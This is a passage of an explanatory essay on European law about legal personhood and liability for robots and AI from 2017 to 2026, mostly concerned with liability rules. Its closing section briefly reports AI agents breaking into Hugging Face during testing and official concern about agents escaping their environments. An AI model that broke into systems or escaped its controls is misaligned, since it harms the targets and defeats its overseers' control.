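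Some lawyers defended electronic personhood on practical grounds. Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* called it "purely functional", a tool for registering, insuring and managing certain devices. Delvaux, in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, traced the idea to experts including Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa, and the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan. Robert van den Hoven van Genderen (2017), in *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?*, favoured a certain legal personhood because robots would carry out tasks with legal effects. On the functional view, personhood is convenient because someone harmed by a robot could bring one claim against the robot and its fund, and leave the manufacturer, programmer and owner to argue about their shares of the liability afterwards.

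Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, gave the most careful reply to the critics in *Apples, oranges, robots* (2018). He agreed that giving robots full legal personhood made no sense at the time, but he thought both sides had confused legal persons with agents that can create rights and obligations for others. An agent can do this without being a legal person. Slaves in ancient Rome were not legal persons, yet they did business, often with a *peculium*, money or property that the head of the household let them manage. It gave their trading partners some security while protecting the master from ruin. Pagallo pointed to modern versions of the peculium, along with registries and insurance, as options missing from the letter's list of three models. He thought whether any of them worked was an empirical question that governments could investigate in special test zones, like those Japan had set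 up for robots.

Pagallo's solution suits contracts better than accidents. Before dealing with a robot, a business can check the register, see that the fund holds €20,000 and refuse to sell the robot anything worth more. The passer-by had no such choice, so a cap that is fair to a business would be harsh on her. This may be why Delvaux exempted personal injury from her own cap.

The technical objection was reasonable in 2018, but the signatories gave no example of how an investigator would trace the fault in a robot that had gone on learning after its sale. The objection also becomes less convincing as machines grow more capable. Participants in the Utrecht seminar raised a related problem that better machines will not remove. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control. Even a very simple program "takes decisions" on a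 loose reading, while no robot qualifies on a strict one, because somebody built it. A law that moved liability onto autonomous robots would need a clear threshold for autonomy, and manufacturers would have a strong interest in where it was set.

The defenders of electronic personality did least to answer the objection that it would shield companies from liability. Companies can also go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid, and the law tolerates this because limited liability encourages people to invest. But the firms that make and run robots are mostly companies, so their investors already have this protection, and an electronic person would add a second layer. Lawmakers could remove the danger by requiring enough insurance to cover any likely accident, but then the insurer would pay the victim whether or not the robot was a person. Paragraph 57 of the resolution proposed insurance that takes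 account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. Such insurance would offer much of the convenience that the defenders wanted from electronic personality.

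## What European law did instead, 2018 to 2026

The Commission never proposed the robotics directive Parliament had requested. Parltrack lists the Commission's formal reply to the resolution as document SP(2017)310. On 25 April 2018, the Commission published a strategy for AI. Nevejans had written the open letter because she feared this strategy would give robots legal personality, but as Pagallo pointed out, the announcement did not mention the idea. The Commission instead promised ethics guidelines by the end of 2018, and guidance by mid-2019 on how the 1985 product liability directive applied to new technology.

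From then on the Commission mostly treated safety and compensation as separate subjects. Its work on safety led to the AI Act of 2024, while its work on compensation led to two proposals in 2022, only one of which became law.

### Why the EU rejected robot personality

Before proposing any of these laws, the Commission consulted two expert groups. Its High-Level Expert Group on AI, which also wrote the ethics guidelines, urged lawmakers in June 2019 not to give AI systems or robots legal personality. The group thought doing so would be incompatible with human responsibility and would create a serious moral hazard. The European Economic and Social Committee had made much the same argument two years earlier, and its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, was a member of the expert group.

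A second group, on liability and new technologies, reported in November 2019 and discussed the 2017 resolution directly. Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, reports that the group's main reason against electronic personhood was that harm from even fully autonomous technology usually results from risks for which a human being or a company can be held responsible. Where it does not, the group preferred new laws directed at people. The group also noted that an electronic person would need its own assets to pay claims. This would in effect cap liability at the value of those assets, and victims would then try to claim against the people behind it. The group considered only liability and took no position on whether an AI system might one day have some role in company law.

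Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* previewed the report's presentation to the Legal Affairs Committee in January 2020. The article described the previous Parliament as having called for legal personality for robots, the same misreading Delvaux had complained about in 2018.

On 20 October 2020 a newly elected Parliament, of which Delvaux was no longer a member, adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25. The German Christian Democrat Axel Voss had drafted it. Members declared that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm these systems cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Parliament had now rejected an option it left open in 2017. Pizzetti calls this a political volte-face, which is a little strong, since the 2017 resolution had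 asked only for a study.

A resolution on intellectual property, adopted the same day, rejected legal personality for AI systems for a different reason. Members feared that people would have less incentive to create if an AI system could own the rights to what it produced. This objection does not depend on the dispute over liability, because it would apply even to a robot with enough insurance to pay every accident victim.

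### What Parliament wanted instead

The civil liability resolution came with a complete draft regulation, which placed liability on the operator. The operator could be the business that uses an AI system and benefits from it, or a company that continuously supplies its data and support services, provided it has some control over the risk. Operators of systems on a high-risk list would be strictly liable and have to take out insurance. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they could prove they were not at fault.

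Parliament capped compensation for high-risk systems at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. If the delivery robot in the earlier example were on the list, the shop owner would recover the full €30,000 and the passer-by the full €200,000. They would not need to show that anyone had been careless, or depend on a fund that held only €20,000.

In a worse accident, a person who needed lifelong care costing €5 million could recover no more than €2 million under the regulation's cap. This limit is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution, which protected personal injury claims. Members could reply that they accepted the new cap in exchange for strict liability, but the victim would still bear the other €3 million unless another law provided a claim.

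Parliament kept compulsory insurance and a form of limited liability from the six options in the 2017 resolution. It dropped the electronic person and rejected a publicly financed EU fund for accidents that insurance did not cover.

### A liability directive that failed

The Commission did not adopt Parliament's regulation. In September 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive that kept liability based on fault and made fault easier to use in court. The proposal had two main tools:

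- **Disclosure.** A court could order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.
- **A presumption of causation.** A victim who proved a breach, and showed that it had probably influenced the system's output, would not have to prove exactly how one led to the other. The victim would still have to show that the output caused the damage.

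Suppose the delivery robot's operator had ignored an instruction to keep it off crowded pavements. The passer-by would have to prove this breach and show that the robot's behaviour had injured her. If the breach had probably affected that behaviour, the court could presume that it had, even if nobody could reconstruct the robot's calculations. But if the operator had followed every instruction, the passer-by would have no claim under these rules, whereas Parliament's strict liability would have covered her. The Commission intended to reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the directive took effect.

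The AI liability proposal never took effect. The Commission announced its withdrawal in the work programme of 11 February 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, links the decision to a wider drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the member states when Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, he said there had been "big reluctance" in the Council, where national governments negotiate, and no prospect of an early agreement. The two explanations are compatible, since the lack of progress in the Council would have made the proposal easier to drop.

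Socialist and Green members want the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act's penalties are fines, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who was one of its lead negotiators, pointed out that fines do not compensate victims.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The Commission had more success with the other half of its 2022 package. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, entered into force on 8 December 2024 and replaces the 1985 directive for products marketed from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether or not it is inside a machine. Manufacturers and companies that sell someone else's product under their own brand are liable for defects without proof of fault.

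The directive directly addresses robots that learn after they are sold. Manufacturers can no longer defend themselves by arguing that a defect probably arose after the sale if it comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective.

Take the visitor injured by a care robot that learned a dangerous habit in someone's home. She could now claim in these steps:

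1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible and asks the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer may have to hand over logs and test results, and even arrange them in a form that she and the judge can understand.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It does the same if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
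3. If the evidence is still too technical for her to prove the defect or the causal link, she has to show only that it is likely. The court can then presume what is missing.
4. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Most of this is what Parliament wanted for victims in 2017, without a new legal person. The manufacturer can still argue that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the robot was under its control. This defence is well suited to robots that behave in ways their makers did not expect. Member states may depart from it within limits, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

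The shop owner in the delivery example gains much less. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so it does not cover €30,000 of damage to a shop and its stock. It also does not cover financial loss on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) under its brand is liable for injury to people, but not for money the agent loses. Victims of such losses must rely on a contract or national fault law, and the withdrawn AI liability directive would have helped them with fault claims.

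Implementation is late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith, an international law firm, divided the 27 member states as follows:

| Progress by about August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
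| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries acted in the autumn. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Delay can cost victims money, because nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private manufacturer. Until a late country passes its law, its courts can only interpret existing rules in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

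### The AI Act and the requests of 2017

The AI Act regulates AI systems before and during their use. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Several of its provisions resemble proposals in the resolution.

| Parliament's request in 2017 | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A European agency for robotics and AI | The AI Office | The Office is part of the Commission, and mainly supervises general-purpose models |
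| A register of advanced robots | An EU database of high-risk systems | The database has entries for systems, not individual machines, and no link to a compensation fund |
| A "black box" recording every transaction and the logic behind decisions | Automatic logs | The logs record events that help to identify risks, not the full logic of each decision |
| Human control at all times | Human oversight, including a means to stop the system | The duty applies only to high-risk systems |
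| A rationale for any AI-assisted decision with substantial effects | A right to an explanation | The right covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems |

The definitions differ more. An AI system under the Act is "machine-based", works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Learning is optional, as it was in the main text of the resolution, but unlike the resolution, the Act does not require the system to have a body.

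Several of these duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, with the Council giving its approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the changes postponed the main duties for standalone high-risk systems, including human oversight, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026, and it closely matches the Delvaux charter's request that designers make robots recognisable as robots.

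The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on the same day. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the Commission began asking companies about their safety practices about three weeks later. The Commission can also fine them. The agency Parliament requested in 2017 would mainly have advised public authorities, so the Office is stronger in this respect.

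These provisions resemble Delvaux's text, but it influenced them indirectly at most. The AI Act's recitals cite the 2019 ethics guidelines and Parliament's October 2020 resolution on AI ethics, but not the 2017 resolution. Logs and stop buttons are also old ideas in machine safety, and the Commission could have arrived at them without Parliament.

The record is better on liability. Parliament's 2020 resolution on civil liability listed the 2017 text among its sources, and the Commission cited the 2020 resolution when it proposed the AI liability directive, which failed. The Product Liability Directive, which survived, came at least as much from the Commission's own review of the 1985 rules, which it had to evaluate regularly anyway. On legal personality for robots, the influence is clear but negative, since the liability experts took up the idea to reject it.

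### Robot personality outside EU law

Some US states have gone further than the EU and prohibited legal personhood for AI outright. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and applies the same rule to land, bodies of water, plants, weather and nonhuman animals. Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The essay *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with such bills since 2022, some of which also declare that AI cannot be conscious.

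Sponsors of the American state bills were often concerned mainly with things other than robots. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost describes a Washington bill that followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. Its sponsor was responding to environmentalists, and AI was one item on a long list. An Ohio sponsor appealed to the belief that only humans bear God's image. In Oklahoma, where the House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, the sponsor's reason was closer to the European debate. He wanted to stop companies from shifting responsibility for accidents "onto the AI".

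Prohibiting legal personality prevents a robot from owing damages, but leaves open whether the manufacturer, the operator or the victim bears the loss. The European liability rules settle more of that question, although they don't ban personality. Rost also objects that none of the state laws expires or requires a scientific review. Neither the Utah statute nor either of these two accounts of the American bills mentions the European resolution.

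The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, was more open to legal personality for AI. Its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, raised the idea as a possible response when an autonomous system causes harm and no person is liable. The Commission did not recommend the step, doubting that existing systems were advanced enough to justify it, but thought it worth discussing because the technology was changing so quickly.

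Academic proposals have also become more limited. Pizzetti, who discusses the 2017 resolution at length, suggests a category of "legal agentivity" between persons and things. The law would recognise that an advanced system can act in legal transactions, but the system would remain a product, without the dignity and rights of a human being. The proposal is close to Pagallo's distinction between agents and persons, and has the same weakness in dealing with accidents.

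*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems basic rights to make contracts, hold property and bring claims. They argue that a system that can gain from trade has less reason to fight humans for what it wants. Their proposal depends on AI systems wanting things, which supporters of the 2017 electronic person did not need to assume because its purpose was to compensate victims. Salib and Goldstein's proposal also carries a risk, because a system with property rights could lawfully accumulate wealth and power.

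### The forecasts against events

Parliament had looked 10 to 15 years ahead, to between 2027 and 2032. As of late 2026, the software agents that most worry European regulators have no bodies, so they would not have met the 2017 definition of a "smart autonomous robot", which required one. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stanciuc reports. The Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

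Parliament did better with its recital on machines that negotiate contracts, which fairly describes some commercial agents. Delvaux's own draft looks better still because it included a warning about losing control of AI, which the committee deleted. Uuk recounts in the interview with Jahangir that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, in her 2026 State of the Union speech, spoke of agents escaping their environments and of systems that might one day improve themselves. The Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, has discussed loss of control on Finnish television.

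The liability rules that Europe eventually adopted also fit the Hugging Face break-in badly. The victim was a company, so it could not have claimed under the new Product Liability Directive even if the agents had been on the market. According to Jahangir, the incidents under investigation happened during testing, before any sale. The Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak now wants a liability act that also covers AI testing and development.
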